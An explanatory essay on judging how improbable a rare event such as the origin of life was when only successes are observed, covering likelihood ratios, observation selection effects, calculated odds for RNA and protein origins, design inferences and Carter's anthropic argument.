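# Inferring how hard a rare event was to produce when only the successes can be observed

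## What it means to ask how hard a rare event was

Life arose on Earth at least once, and much later a species evolved that could ask how likely that had been. The question is hard to answer because we can observe only the successes. A planet where life never started, or never got past microbes, has nobody on it to record the failure. Inferring how improbable an event was from its successes alone is a problem in probability theory, philosophy and astrobiology (the study of life in the universe).

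Suppose that, on one hypothesis, human-level intelligence evolves on one in ten of the planets that have life. On a rival hypothesis, evolution needs so much luck that intelligence at that level evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. The second figure comes from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what human evolution implies about the prospects for AI. On both hypotheses, every civilisation that exists will find that evolution produced its ancestors. So the fact that humans evolved does not, alone, obviously favour either hypothesis.

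### Chance per trial

Difficulty, in this context, is a probability. One first fixes what counts as a single attempt, or trial: one planet, say, or one run of an experiment. The chance per trial, p, is the probability that one attempt produces the event, and N is the number of attempts. Where an attempt goes on continuously, a rate λ (the chance per unit of time) is more convenient. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) treats abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry, in this way, as a probability per unit time per Earth-like planet. The time available is the habitable window, T, during which a planet can support the evolution in question; Shulman and Bostrom put Earth's at about 5.5 billion years, most of it already gone. If λ stays constant throughout the window, then

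p = 1 − e^(−λT)

which is close to λT as long as λT is small. An event with a rate of one per 100 billion years has roughly a 5% chance of happening on a planet with a window like Earth's.

How hard an event was to produce depends on what counts as a trial. Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each creature is a trial, N is enormous for Earth alone, whereas Earth is only one trial if each planet counts as one. A tiny chance per creature is compatible with a chance per planet close to 1, so "one in a trillion" means little without a stated unit of trial.

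Surprise is one of several things that are easily mistaken for a low p. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, uses coins and lotteries to separate surprise from improbability. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of 2^−100, about one in 10^30, but people would be surprised by 100 heads in a row and not by a jumble of heads and tails. Similarly, a given ticket-holder has the same one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion tickets as of winning three lotteries with a thousand tickets each. People aren't surprised when somebody wins the large lottery, since someone had to, but they suspect a fix when one person wins all three small ones.

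The philosopher Paul Horwich, whose account Bostrom discusses, holds that an outcome is surprising if it was very improbable given what one believed about the set-up, if it makes that belief much less credible, and if some alternative explanation (implausible at first, though not wildly so) would have made it very probable. This may not be quite right. George Schlesinger objected with the case of a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys three houses, the only buildings one man owned. That is surprising even though we can think of no alternative explanation. Either way, surprise depends partly on the observer's expectations, while p depends only on the set-up.

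The number of trials is harder to keep apart from p, because the two jointly settle whether the event happens at all. If the trials are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The probability p of rolling a double six with two dice is 1/36. The chance of seeing at least one is 2.8% with one roll, a little over 50% with 25 rolls, and 94% with 100 rolls, though p is the same on every roll. In general, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on the product pN. The event will probably not happen at all if N is far below 1/p, and almost certainly will if N is several times 1/p. Life could therefore be almost certain to arise somewhere in the universe and still be very unlikely on any given planet. For this reason, Balbi and Lingam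 (2023) warn in *Beyond Mediocrity* that a large number of habitable worlds does not by itself imply a high probability that life is common.

How hard a product was to reach depends on the route to it, so its complexity doesn't settle the question. In the easier of Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. In the harder one, workable designs are rare and no such path leads to them. The finished brain could be equally complex in both. Eyes are complex but have evolved in many animal lineages, albeit with some molecular parts inherited from a common ancestor. A particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is very simple, but so improbable that nobody will ever produce it by repeated tossing.

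### One success, heard of in two ways

Bayes' rule is the general method for working out what a success shows about p. Its odds form compares two hypotheses, H1 and H2, in the light of evidence E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

Here P(H1 | E) means the probability of H1 given the evidence E. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under H1 than under H2. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

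A chemist thinks a reaction is equally likely to yield crystals in one run out of ten (the "easy" hypothesis) or in one run out of a thousand ("hard"). She picks a run before anyone knows its result, then finds that it produced crystals. This result is 100 times as likely if the reaction is easy as if it is hard, so the likelihood ratio is 100 and her odds move from 1:1 to 100:1 in favour of easy.

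Suppose instead that laboratories around the world carry out 10,000 runs, nobody reports the failures, and she hears that a run has yielded crystals. She would have heard this if at least one run had succeeded. Under the easy hypothesis, that was almost certain. Under the hard hypothesis, its probability was 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.00005, so her odds stay practically even, although the crystals may be identical to those from the run she picked.

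How much she loses depends on the number of runs behind the report:

| Runs (N) | Chance of a success to report if p = 1/10 | Chance if p = 1/1,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 65 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99.995% | 1.00005 |

With 100 runs, the report is still decent evidence against the hard hypothesis, because on that hypothesis there would probably have been nothing to report. Similarly, Bostrom says that the existence of intelligent life on Earth fails to distinguish between the hypotheses provided that intelligent life would have evolved somewhere on both of them. If a planet with life has a one in 10^1000 chance of producing intelligent life, it takes something like 10^1000 such planets to meet this condition. In a much smaller universe, there would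 most likely be no observers at all on that hypothesis, so the existence of humans would count heavily against it. The puzzle about the two hypotheses therefore assumes that the universe is large enough to meet the condition.

More reports from successes alone would not show how hard the event was. Bostrom imagines humans using telepathy to ask every intelligent being in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet too. All of them would answer yes, however hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. Comparing the number of replies with the number of planets would help. Similarly, 10,000 runs of the reaction should yield about 1,000 successes if it is easy and about 10 if it is hard, so a chemist who could count both runs and successes could tell which it is.

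A success that people hear about only because it succeeded can also be evidence about N, if they already know p. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room just as someone rolls a double six and concludes that there must have been many rolls that evening. This is a mistake, which Hacking called the inverse gambler's fallacy, because that roll had a 1 in 36 chance however many came before it. In Bostrom's version, the gambler has to wait outside until a double six comes up, so seeing one does give him reason to think there have been many rolls. The chance of at least one double six is 94% in 100 rolls and 2.8% in a single roll, a likelihood ratio of about 34. The gambler outside the door and the chemist waiting for news both learn about the product pN, but they cannot separate p from N using a single report of success.

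Researchers disagree about whether Earth resembles the run picked in advance or the run that made the news. *Origins of Life* (2017) takes the latter view. Because the first planet available for study had to be one with life, it puts the likelihood ratio between "life is common" and "life is rare" at 1. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues instead for evaluating the probabilities as of before life began, which would bring Earth closer to the run picked in advance. If the ratio is near 1, observing life on Earth barely changes the prior odds. Balbi and Lingam similarly calculate that the single fact that life has appeared on Earth only weakly constrains the minimum probability of abiogenesis, and that the choice of prior has the largest effect on the result.

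### Eddington's net

The standard illustration of filtered evidence comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington's book *The Philosophy of Physical Science*. In the passage, which Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes* reproduces, a fish scientist casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea-creature is less than two inches long and that all sea-creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that this net can't catch. The scientist replies that whatever the net can't catch isn't fish. Eddington was writing about the limits of physical knowledge, and his net stood for the human senses and intellect. Later writers borrowed it to make a point about evidence.

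A filter undermines inferences about the trait it selects for and about any trait correlated with it. The mesh sorts sea-creatures by size, so the catch is no evidence about their minimum length, but it is still fairly good evidence about whether they have gills, because the mesh does not sort them by gills.

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, restates the example in terms of likelihoods. A pond holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and each throw of the net is certain to bring up exactly one fish. A large fish comes up, which favours "mostly large". Then the angler notices that the holes in the net are too wide to hold a small fish. With that net, a large fish was certain on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1. This follows from the requirement of total evidence, the principle that people should reason from the strongest statement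 of what they know. Kotzen illustrates it with someone who sees a harmless corn snake approaching, and who would have some evidence of impending death if they knew only that it was a snake.

This raises what Kotzen calls the line-drawing problem. The angler should take the size of the holes in the net into account. But the process also ended with a large fish in the net. If the angler takes that as given too, then a large fish was certain on every hypothesis, even with a fine mesh, and no catch could ever be evidence of anything. Kotzen regards this as one reason to reject the usual way of building background information into such arguments. With the crystals, the line is easy to draw. The chemist takes the reporting rule as given and treats the report as the evidence. It is much less clear whether the observer's existence belongs with the background or with the evidence, and much of the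 disagreement about the origin of life is over this question.

### Missing reports and missing observers

An observation selection effect, in the broad sense, is a bias that arises because nobody could have observed, or would have reported, some of the outcomes. The reporting kind has long been familiar. In 1620 Francis Bacon told of a man who was shown a temple painting of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where the painter had put those who drowned after making their vows. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, gives a modern equivalent in hedge funds. If firms quietly close the funds that do badly, they can truthfully advertise that the remaining ones beat the market. Sandberg also describes how the statistician Abraham Wald studied the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat in the Second World War. Wald advised putting armour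 where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had mostly not returned.

In each of these cases, somebody could find the failures with some effort. An air force knows how many aircraft took off. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, an online version of the opening chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that people on shore could have noticed that the drowned sailors were missing. Bostrom therefore reserves the term "observation selection effect" for biases that come from the need for an observer to exist, and does not apply it to Bacon's story.

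Selection by existence is harder to correct for, because a failed trial leaves no one there to notice it. Sandberg's toy model shows how far this can distort an estimate. A disaster strikes a planet with probability P and, if it strikes, makes the planet uninhabitable with probability Q. Observers appear only on planets that escaped the disaster or stayed habitable after it. If they later meet and pool their fossil records, the share of their planets that show signs of the disaster will be P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). With P at 50% and Q at 90%, that share is about 9%. It falls as Q rises, so the universe would look safer to these observers if the disaster were deadlier.

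This effect has limits, however. Humans had to find themselves on a planet with life, but, as *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* points out, they did not have to find themselves in a galaxy with life on another planet, or on a planet where life began several times independently. Either discovery would be free of this bias and would give much stronger grounds for thinking that life is common.

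One question is whether we can estimate p directly from chemistry, without using the fact that life arose. Another is whether the existence of observers is itself evidence. The two main rules for reasoning as an observer, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, give conflicting answers. The timing of events in Earth's history may provide information that their occurrence alone does not, though less than one might expect if evolution required "hard steps", which typically take far longer than the habitable window. Some writers also apply the reasoning to artificial intelligence, arguing that engineers can probably build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it.

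## Calculated odds against life arising by chance

If chemists knew how life began, they could in principle calculate p for a planet like the early Earth from the chemistry, without relying on the fact that life is here. Nobody knows the route, so any such calculation has to assume one. The astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe did this in *Evolution from Space* (1981). They put the chance of obtaining all of life's 2,000 or so enzymes (the proteins that speed up a cell's reactions) in a random trial at one in 10^40,000, equivalent to a chance of one in 10^20 for each enzyme, multiplied together 2,000 times. Hoyle compared this with the chance that a tornado in a junkyard would assemble a Boeing 747, and argued that life had come to Earth from space.

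Later estimates mostly start from RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit called nucleotides. Some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, speed up reactions as enzymes do. RNA could therefore have served as both gene and catalyst before cells made proteins, a hypothetical stage that biologists call the RNA world. The difficulty is then producing the first RNA that can copy RNA, because natural selection can begin once copying works.

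### Random RNA in a very large universe

Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, makes the deliberately generous assumption that the observable universe has 10^21 habitable planets, each making RNA in 1% of a layer 10 kilometres thick, at a rate of one molecule per cubic centimetre per second, for 10 billion years. This gives about 1.5 × 10^61 molecules. There are 4^n possible sequences of n nucleotides, so this number of attempts should produce one particular sequence of about 102 nucleotides once. The generous assumptions have little effect on this length, since ten times as many attempts would add fewer than two nucleotides.

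Koonin accepts that a ribozyme of about 100 nucleotides might be able to copy RNA. The greater problem is translation, the machinery that makes proteins from RNA instructions, which has no obvious use until its core parts all exist. If a primitive version had to arise by chance along with a means of copying, Koonin estimates that the two would need at least 1,800 nucleotides. The expected number of such events in the observable universe would then be below 10^−1018.

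Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, models how the chains grow. Nucleotides attach one at a time at random, so the number of chains that reach a length of l falls off roughly as 1/l!. If only one sequence of that length works, the number of stars needed to expect a single origin of life is about

l! × 4^l / C

Here C is the number of nucleotides available per star, summed over the yearly cycles of chain growth. Totani's baseline is about 5 × 10^32, the product of 0.1 habitable planets per star, 10^25 nucleotides per planet and 500 million cycles.

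| Length of the first active RNA (nucleotides) | Stars needed |
|---|---|
| 21 | 1 |
| 27 | 10^11 (a galaxy) |
| 32 | 10^22 (the observable universe) |
| 40 | 10^39 |
| 66 | 10^100 |

Totani thinks an RNA would need at least about 40 nucleotides to copy RNA. If chains grow only in this way, one that long is unlikely to form with the right sequence anywhere in the observable universe. But the universe is probably much larger than the part we can see. According to the theory of inflation, it went through a brief period of exponential expansion very early on. If inflation lasted twice as long as needed to explain what astronomers observe, the whole universe has about 10^100 stars, enough to expect an active RNA of 66 nucleotides to form.

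Koonin and Totani accept a minute p and make up for it with a huge N. (Whether observers may treat their own existence this way is a separate dispute.) Their proposals can still be tested. Both say that finding life with an independent origin elsewhere in the observable universe would count against pure chance, and Koonin adds that demonstrating a route from simple RNA to translation would too.

### Two bits a year

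The preprint *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) estimates how quickly chemistry would have had to accumulate information to build a first cell. Endres puts the cell's information content at 10^9 bits. Most of this comes from the size of the compressed code for a computer simulation of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, whose genes hold only about 10^6 bits. Accumulating 10^9 bits over 500 million years takes about 2 bits a year. This looks easy if progress is steady, because Endres estimates that early chemistry could have supplied 100 bits a second at perfect efficiency.

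Forming a cell by chance looks hopeless if progress keeps reversing. Endres models this progress as a random walk that holds its direction for a persistence time τ. If τ is one year, the walk takes about 10^17 years to reach the cell, some ten million times the age of the universe. For the walk to finish within 500 million years, τ would have to be 250 million years.

This result depends heavily on the speed of the walk. Endres's formula for the waiting time is I²/(2v²τ), where I is the information needed, v the speed and τ the persistence time. He sets v to I/T, the minimum speed that would suffice if progress were steady over the available time T. The formula then reduces to T²/(2τ), which does not depend on the complexity of the cell, so a cell a thousand times simpler would take just as long. But at 100 bits a second, a walk with a persistence time of only one second would cover 10^9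 bits in about 1.6 million years. Endres calls the inputs crude and offers the framework as a way to structure the discussion. It gives rates and waiting times but no value for p.

### Four mistakes

Choosing the target after the event is probably the most familiar mistake. A pack of cards can be dealt to four players in about 5 × 10^28 ways, so each deal has a chance of about one in 5 × 10^28, but an ordinary deal is no evidence of cheating. A remarkable deal should be judged by the chance of getting any deal that would have seemed equally remarkable. If there are a billion of these, that chance is a billion times higher, though still only about one in 5 × 10^19. Hoyle's target was the set of enzymes that cells have now, but the relevant target is any chemistry that could have started evolution, and nobody knows how many such chemistries there are.

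Another mistake is to assume that everything came together in one step. Someone who throws ten dice until all of them show six at once will need about 60 million throws on average. If they can keep the sixes and rethrow the rest, they'll need about 17. Similarly, if evolution could find Hoyle's enzymes one at a time and keep each of them, it would take about 2 × 10^23 attempts, rather than 10^40,000.

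But natural selection can't preserve a useful molecule before there is any copying, and it won't preserve a part that is useless by itself, which is Koonin's point about translation. In the review *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, Higgs (2026) argues that selection could have begun before the first ribozyme, because RNA strands can serve as templates for new strands without a catalyst. Some strands would have been easier to copy or slower to break down, whether or not they did anything useful. Higgs acknowledges that no experiment has clearly shown such copying continuing over many generations, and doubts that this early selection would have favoured ribozymes in particular. It would have helped keep new sequences forming, but functional ones would still have arisen by chance.

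Calculations also go wrong by counting only one working sequence when many would work. A thief who tries one code on a four-digit lock has a one in 10,000 chance if a single code opens it, and one in 100 if a hundred codes do. Calculations can also err by treating all sequences as equally likely when the supply of building blocks is uneven. *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* (2014) illustrates this with self-copying programs in a digital world, written in an alphabet of 26 instructions. If all instructions are equally likely, the odds of getting one simple 15-instruction program by chance are one in 26^15, or about one in 10^21. A suitably biased supply of instructions reduces the information that must arise by chance from 15 instructions' worth to 5, which improves the odds to about one in 12 million.

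Finally, whether an event is likely to happen at all depends on both its probability per attempt, p, and the number of attempts, N. Higgs writes the odds as one in 10^B and the number of attempts as 10^A. The expected number of successes, pN, is then 10^(A−B), which exceeds one only if A is larger than B.

Counting the trials doesn't help if B is wrong. Higgs discusses a calculation by Stephen Meyer, who argues that life needed an intelligent designer. Meyer puts the odds of a working protein of 150 amino acids at one in 10^164 and allows for as many as 10^140 attempts in the history of the observable universe. This N is absurdly generous, as Higgs says, but Meyer's target is a fairly long protein that has to form all at once. Higgs substitutes an RNA of 45 nucleotides, which has only about 10^27 possible sequences.

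Part of that improvement comes from Higgs's assumption that earlier chemistry had already ensured the right bonds and mirror-image forms for RNA. Meyer's figure includes a factor of about 10^90 for getting every bond right and every amino acid in the correct one of its two mirror-image forms. If each bond and each mirror-image form in RNA were also a coin toss, that would add a factor of about 10^27 for 45 nucleotides.

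### Measuring the frequency instead

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched a library of random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, for any that bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. *The Legend of ATP*, a review, reports that they found four families of binding proteins among 6 × 10^12 sequences. There are about 10^104 possible sequences of that length, so assuming that only one of them binds ATP would underestimate the fraction that do by about 92 orders of magnitude.

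Binding a molecule is easier than what most enzymes do. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* puts Keefe and Szostak's frequency at roughly one in 10^12, but objects that no random library has ever produced a true enzyme, one that holds its target in a precisely shaped site and alters it. So the frequency shouldn't be applied to Hoyle's enzymes. Even if it were, the odds for 2,000 enzymes would still be one in 10^24,000, mainly because the calculation assumes they all had to appear at once.

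The most relevant experiment for RNA produced QT45, a 45-nucleotide ribozyme that has made both its complementary strand (the matching strand that serves as the template for a new copy) and a copy of itself, in separate reactions. Earlier ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 nucleotides long, and none could make either itself or its complementary strand. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) started with about 1.2 × 10^13 sequences, each with a random stretch of 20, 30 or 40 nucleotides. After 11 rounds of selection, they had three unrelated ribozymes that could extend an RNA chain along a template. They improved one of these by mutation and further selection, then trimmed it to make QT45.

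Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one in 10^16 random sequences would fold into this kind of ribozyme. A quarter of a milligram of random RNA 45 nucleotides long would then contain one on average. If only the exact sequence of QT45 worked, about 30 tonnes would be needed. A pool as small as theirs had only about a one in a thousand chance of containing this kind, yet they found three different kinds, so other ribozymes can probably perform the same function.

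QT45 isn't yet a self-sustaining replicator. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% after 72 days, by which time roughly a third of the ribozymes would have broken down, given their half-life of about 117 days in standard conditions. The experimenters supplied the RNA in ready-made pieces of three nucleotides, and in one reaction a piece of six. QT45 also makes too many errors. In a model by Gianni and colleagues, less than 0.5% of a population would remain active at QT45's present accuracy of 93% to 94% per nucleotide, compared with about 12% at the 97.4% that another ribozyme has achieved.

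The measured frequency can be put into Totani's formula. For one exact sequence of 45 nucleotides, the formula requires about 10^50 stars. With a frequency of one in 10^16, the number falls to about 10^39, and it falls to about 10^36 if three successes in 1.2 × 10^13 sequences reflect how common such ribozymes are. They may not, because selections that find nothing are less likely to be published. One experiment has lowered the estimate by 11 to 14 orders of magnitude, but it still far exceeds the 10^22 stars in the observable universe.

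Almost all of what remains is the term l!, which is about 10^56 for 45 nucleotides. This term comes from the assumption that chains grow only by adding single nucleotides at random, in short cycles that start from scratch, and it does not depend on how rare ribozymes are. Higgs starts from a pool of existing RNA chains, so the term does not appear. The disagreement is therefore about what length of RNA chain could form on the early Earth. Totani notes that recent experiments had conclusively made chains of only about ten nucleotides without enzymes, though he also considers a variant in which some chains survive from one cycle to the next, which makes long chains much easier to form. Higgs considers the case for a natural supply of RNA strong, but concedes that this is a second-hand judgement on organic chemistry.

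The chain also needs a supply of nucleotides, and each earlier stage has its own unknown odds. Szostak, who has spent much of his career on these problems, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote in Scientific American's *Was Life on Earth Inevitable or Incredible?* that nobody can yet estimate the probability of the entire sequence of steps. That seems to me to fit the calculations above, which are informative about particular mechanisms but don't give a value of p for life.

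### Improbable compared with what?

Suppose that someone did establish a tiny p for life by chance. It would be tempting to conclude that chance is refuted, but this doesn't follow. Only the likelihood ratio matters, so an observation with a probability of one in a million on one hypothesis still favours it over a rival that made the observation a one in a billion event. Evidence E therefore lowers the probability of a chance hypothesis C only if E is more probable when C is false:

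P(C | E) < P(C) if and only if P(E | not-C) > P(E | C)

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a leading defender of intelligent design, tried to do without such a comparison in *The Design Inference* (1998). He first considers whether some regularity, such as a law of nature, explains the event, and then whether chance does. He rejects chance if the event is extremely improbable and also fits a "specification", a pattern that one can state independently of the event. This requirement is meant to exclude targets chosen after the fact. If he rejects both explanations, he attributes the event to design. To allow for the number of trials, he proposed a threshold of one in 10^150, based on the number of particles in the observable universe and how often they could change state.

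One of Dembski's examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who was supposed to draw lots for the top place on the ballot. Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. If the draws were fair, the chance of Democrats coming first at least 40 times would be about one in 50 billion.

The philosophers Branden Fitelson, Christopher Stephens and Elliott Sober replied in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999) that design can't be established just by ruling out the alternatives. One has to estimate how probable the observation would be if there were a designer, which depends on the designer's aims and abilities. This is easy for Caputo. If he put his own party first 95% of the time, a result like this had a probability of about 39%, some 20 billion times higher than with fair draws. Nobody has a comparable figure for how likely a designer would be to make RNA or bacteria.

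Dembski replied in later writings that people recognise design without first working out what a designer would probably do, and that statisticians routinely reject a chance hypothesis without specifying a rival. He also argued that his critics rely on specifications themselves, since they consider the chance of 40 or more Democrats rather than the exact sequence of draws. But the comparison also works for the exact sequence, which is about 14 billion times as probable if Caputo favoured his party 95% of the time as it is with fair draws. Dembski is right that significance tests needn't name an alternative, but such a test can at most show that one particular chance hypothesis fits badly, not that design fits better than some chemical process nobody has thought of.

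### Does the search for a better explanation rest on a mistake?

The same point about comparison is also a problem for scientists who have no interest in design. In *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007), the philosopher Roger White observes that researchers agree on little except that life did not arise merely by chance. They believe this before they have worked out an alternative, and the belief motivates them to look for one. White thinks the improbability of life arising by chance gives them no reason for that belief.

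*Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake* (Knab, 2016) explains White's argument with three arrangements of pebbles on a beach. Pebbles lying in order of size suggest that waves sorted them, because physical processes often link size to position. Pebbles forming a smiling stick figure suggest that a person arranged them. A haphazard scatter may be just as improbable as either, but neither waves nor people would make that particular scatter more likely, so it gives no reason to doubt that the pebbles landed there by chance.

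Most scientists don't take seriously the idea that a purposeful agent produced life, which leaves an unintentional bias in the laws of nature as the alternative to chance. But White sees no reason to expect such a bias to favour life over the countless other things molecules could do. Life's importance to us doesn't make unintentional laws more likely to produce it. If life is no more probable given some unknown bias than given chance, its existence doesn't change the probability that it arose by chance.

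Knab replies that being ignorant of a bias's direction doesn't make the evidence neutral. He imagines a coin formed by natural forces deep in the Earth, which could be weighted to any degree either way. A single toss is as likely to land heads with this coin as with a fair one. Two heads in a row have a probability of 1/3 with the natural coin and 1/4 with the fair one, so they count slightly against fairness, even though nobody had any reason to expect a bias towards heads. Repetition in general is evidence of bias. A nine-letter string with four a's, three l's and two k's is about 82 times as probable on a 26-key typewriter with unknown biases as on one whose keys are all equally likely. A string of nine different letters is about 3.5 times as probable on the typewriter with equally likely keys.

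Knab argues that self-replicating molecules resemble the repetitive string because DNA uses the same few components over and over. White had anticipated this argument and denied that the molecular parts form a simple repetitive pattern. Knab finds the denial incredible, but the repetition in DNA seems to me weaker evidence than he supposes.

Life draws on a small set of building blocks, but the calculated odds mostly concern the order of those blocks. Billions of years of copying would produce repetition in modern DNA however the first replicator arose.

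Knab's other objection concerns prior probabilities. Knab imagines a natural die with a quintillion (10^18) sides, which is either fair or weighted so that it always lands on one particular side. Fairness and each of the quintillion possible weightings get the same prior probability. If the die lands on 42, it is then a quintillion times more probable that it always lands on 42 than that it is fair. White's principle still holds, because the roll hasn't lowered the probability that the die is fair, which was negligible from the start.

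This shows that chance can remain improbable even when the evidence doesn't count against it. But its probability then depends entirely on the priors. Someone who started out 50% confident that the die was fair, and divided the rest evenly among the possible weightings, would still be 50% confident after the roll. Knab thinks we know too little about the early Earth to favour chance in this way, and would give "life was very likely or inevitable" about the same prior weight as "life was a fluke". White could answer that most possible biases would favour something other than life.

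Researchers can start experiments before settling this question. A chemist who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that an efficient route to RNA exists may still find it worth looking for. If she finds one, she will have a specific alternative to chance, and she can begin to measure how likely it is to produce life.

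## Whether our own existence is evidence that life arises easily

Until a chemist finds such a route, Earth is the only trial whose result we know, and life arose here. Many people take this as a sign that life arises easily, because Earth seems fairly ordinary and what happened here has probably happened on plenty of other planets. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, replies that by the same reasoning shoelaces should be common throughout the galaxy, since Earth has those too. He also compares Earth to a marble that turns red when touched. Someone who draws such a marble from a bag and sees red learns nothing about the colours of the others.

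The astrophysicist Brandon Carter gave the standard argument that life on Earth is no evidence either way about whether life arises easily in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had made the same point in 1981 and called the popular inference that life arises easily because it arose here "the statistical fallacy".

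### Carter's argument

Carter begins with an example like Eddington's net. A farmer sets a trap to find out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, and catches a mouse. The trap is too small for a rat, so unless mice were very rare, the first catch would have been a mouse whichever animal was eating the wheat.

The argument about life has the same form. Let A be the hypothesis that life is common on habitable planets, B the hypothesis that it is rare, and E the observation that Earth has life.

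1. Anyone who asks how easily life arises must already be alive, on a planet with life.
2. So the first habitable planet that any observers get to examine, their own, will have life on it whether life is common or rare.
3. Given this selection effect, P(E | A) and P(E | B) both equal 1.
4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the observation changes nothing:

P(A | E) = 1 × P(A) / [1 × P(A) + 1 × P(B)] = P(A)

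Someone who was 30% confident that life is common should still be 30% confident after noticing that Earth has it. Carter accepted that finding life on a second, randomly chosen planet would favour the hypothesis that life is common.

The step that needs most care is the third. Carter makes every probability in the calculation conditional on the selection conditions, meaning whatever had to be true for the observation to take place. That includes the prior odds. He also says that there is no absolute distinction between a selection condition and a piece of evidence, so long as one takes every relevant fact into account somewhere. Suppose, then, that we count the existence of observers, O, as evidence. The likelihood ratio now has two factors:

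[P(O | A) / P(O | B)] × [P(E | O, A) / P(E | O, B)]

The factor on the right is always 1, because observers always find life on their own planet. The factor on the left compares how probable it was that any observers would exist. It is also close to 1, and the argument works, if the universe meets Bostrom's condition, which is that it is so large that observers would almost certainly exist somewhere even if life is rare. Carter included a similar condition in his barn example, where the trap was sure to catch a mouse only if mice were not too rare, but he did not include one for planets.

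The case that first drew his attention to the problem does meet this condition. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in natural units, roughly matches a power of the strength of gravity. He proposed that gravity weakens over time in a way that preserves the match. Robert Dicke later pointed out that creatures like us can exist only while ordinary stars are burning, and that the lifetime of these stars depends on gravity in the same way. Observers should therefore see the match even if gravity never changes. Since both theories allow for observers at some time, the match doesn't favour Dirac's.

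### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie devised the standard counterexample. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen. They all fire, and he finds that he is still alive. He could not have observed anything else, but he seems entitled to suspect that they meant to miss.

Suppose a prisoner survives a firing squad of twelve marksmen, each of whom misses by accident one time in ten. All twelve will miss by accident once in 10^12 volleys. If the prisoner had thought there was a one in a million chance of a plot to spare him, he should now think the odds are about a million to one in favour of a plot.

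Elliott Sober at first denied that the prisoner's survival is evidence that the squad intended to miss, because the prisoner could not have observed his own death. By the same argument, his survival is no evidence that the guns jammed or were loaded with blanks. A bystander could have seen the prisoner die, so Sober's argument would still let the bystander treat the survival as evidence. This is odd, because both were watching the same squad before it fired. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, finds Sober's position highly implausible and notes that Sober later changed his mind.

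*The Abiogenesis Timescale* takes a less dramatic counterexample from the philosopher Cory Juhl: our existence is evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, although no human could have observed that outcome.

The two factors show where Sober's original argument went wrong. Given that the prisoner is alive to look, he is certain to find himself alive, whether or not there was a plot. But the probability that he would be alive to look was 1 with a plot and one in 10^12 without one. An observation can therefore still be evidence even if we could not have observed anything else.

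This doesn't refute Carter's conclusion, because the prisoner, like the run the chemist picked in advance, was identified before the outcome was known. Suppose that 10^15 prisoners each face twelve marksmen, and a radio station interviews one of the survivors. Even if no squad ever means to miss, about a thousand prisoners will survive by luck, so the station would have someone to interview either way. Its listeners therefore learn almost nothing about whether squads generally aim to miss. The survivor can reasonably conclude something different, because he was following his own squad from the start, whereas the listeners heard about it only because he survived.

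Nobody was waiting on the early Earth to see whether life would start. In this respect we are more like the listeners, but the case is hard because we are also the survivors.

### Evidence that everyone already had

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, makes a different objection: Carter set the likelihoods to 1 only because the evidence was already in. This is an instance of the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). If a scientist already knows E, then P(E) is 1, and so is P(E | H) for any hypothesis H that isn't ruled out. Bayes' rule then gives

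P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

and E can't support anything. Yet scientists use old evidence all the time. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for some fifty years when Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists still took it as strong support for the theory.

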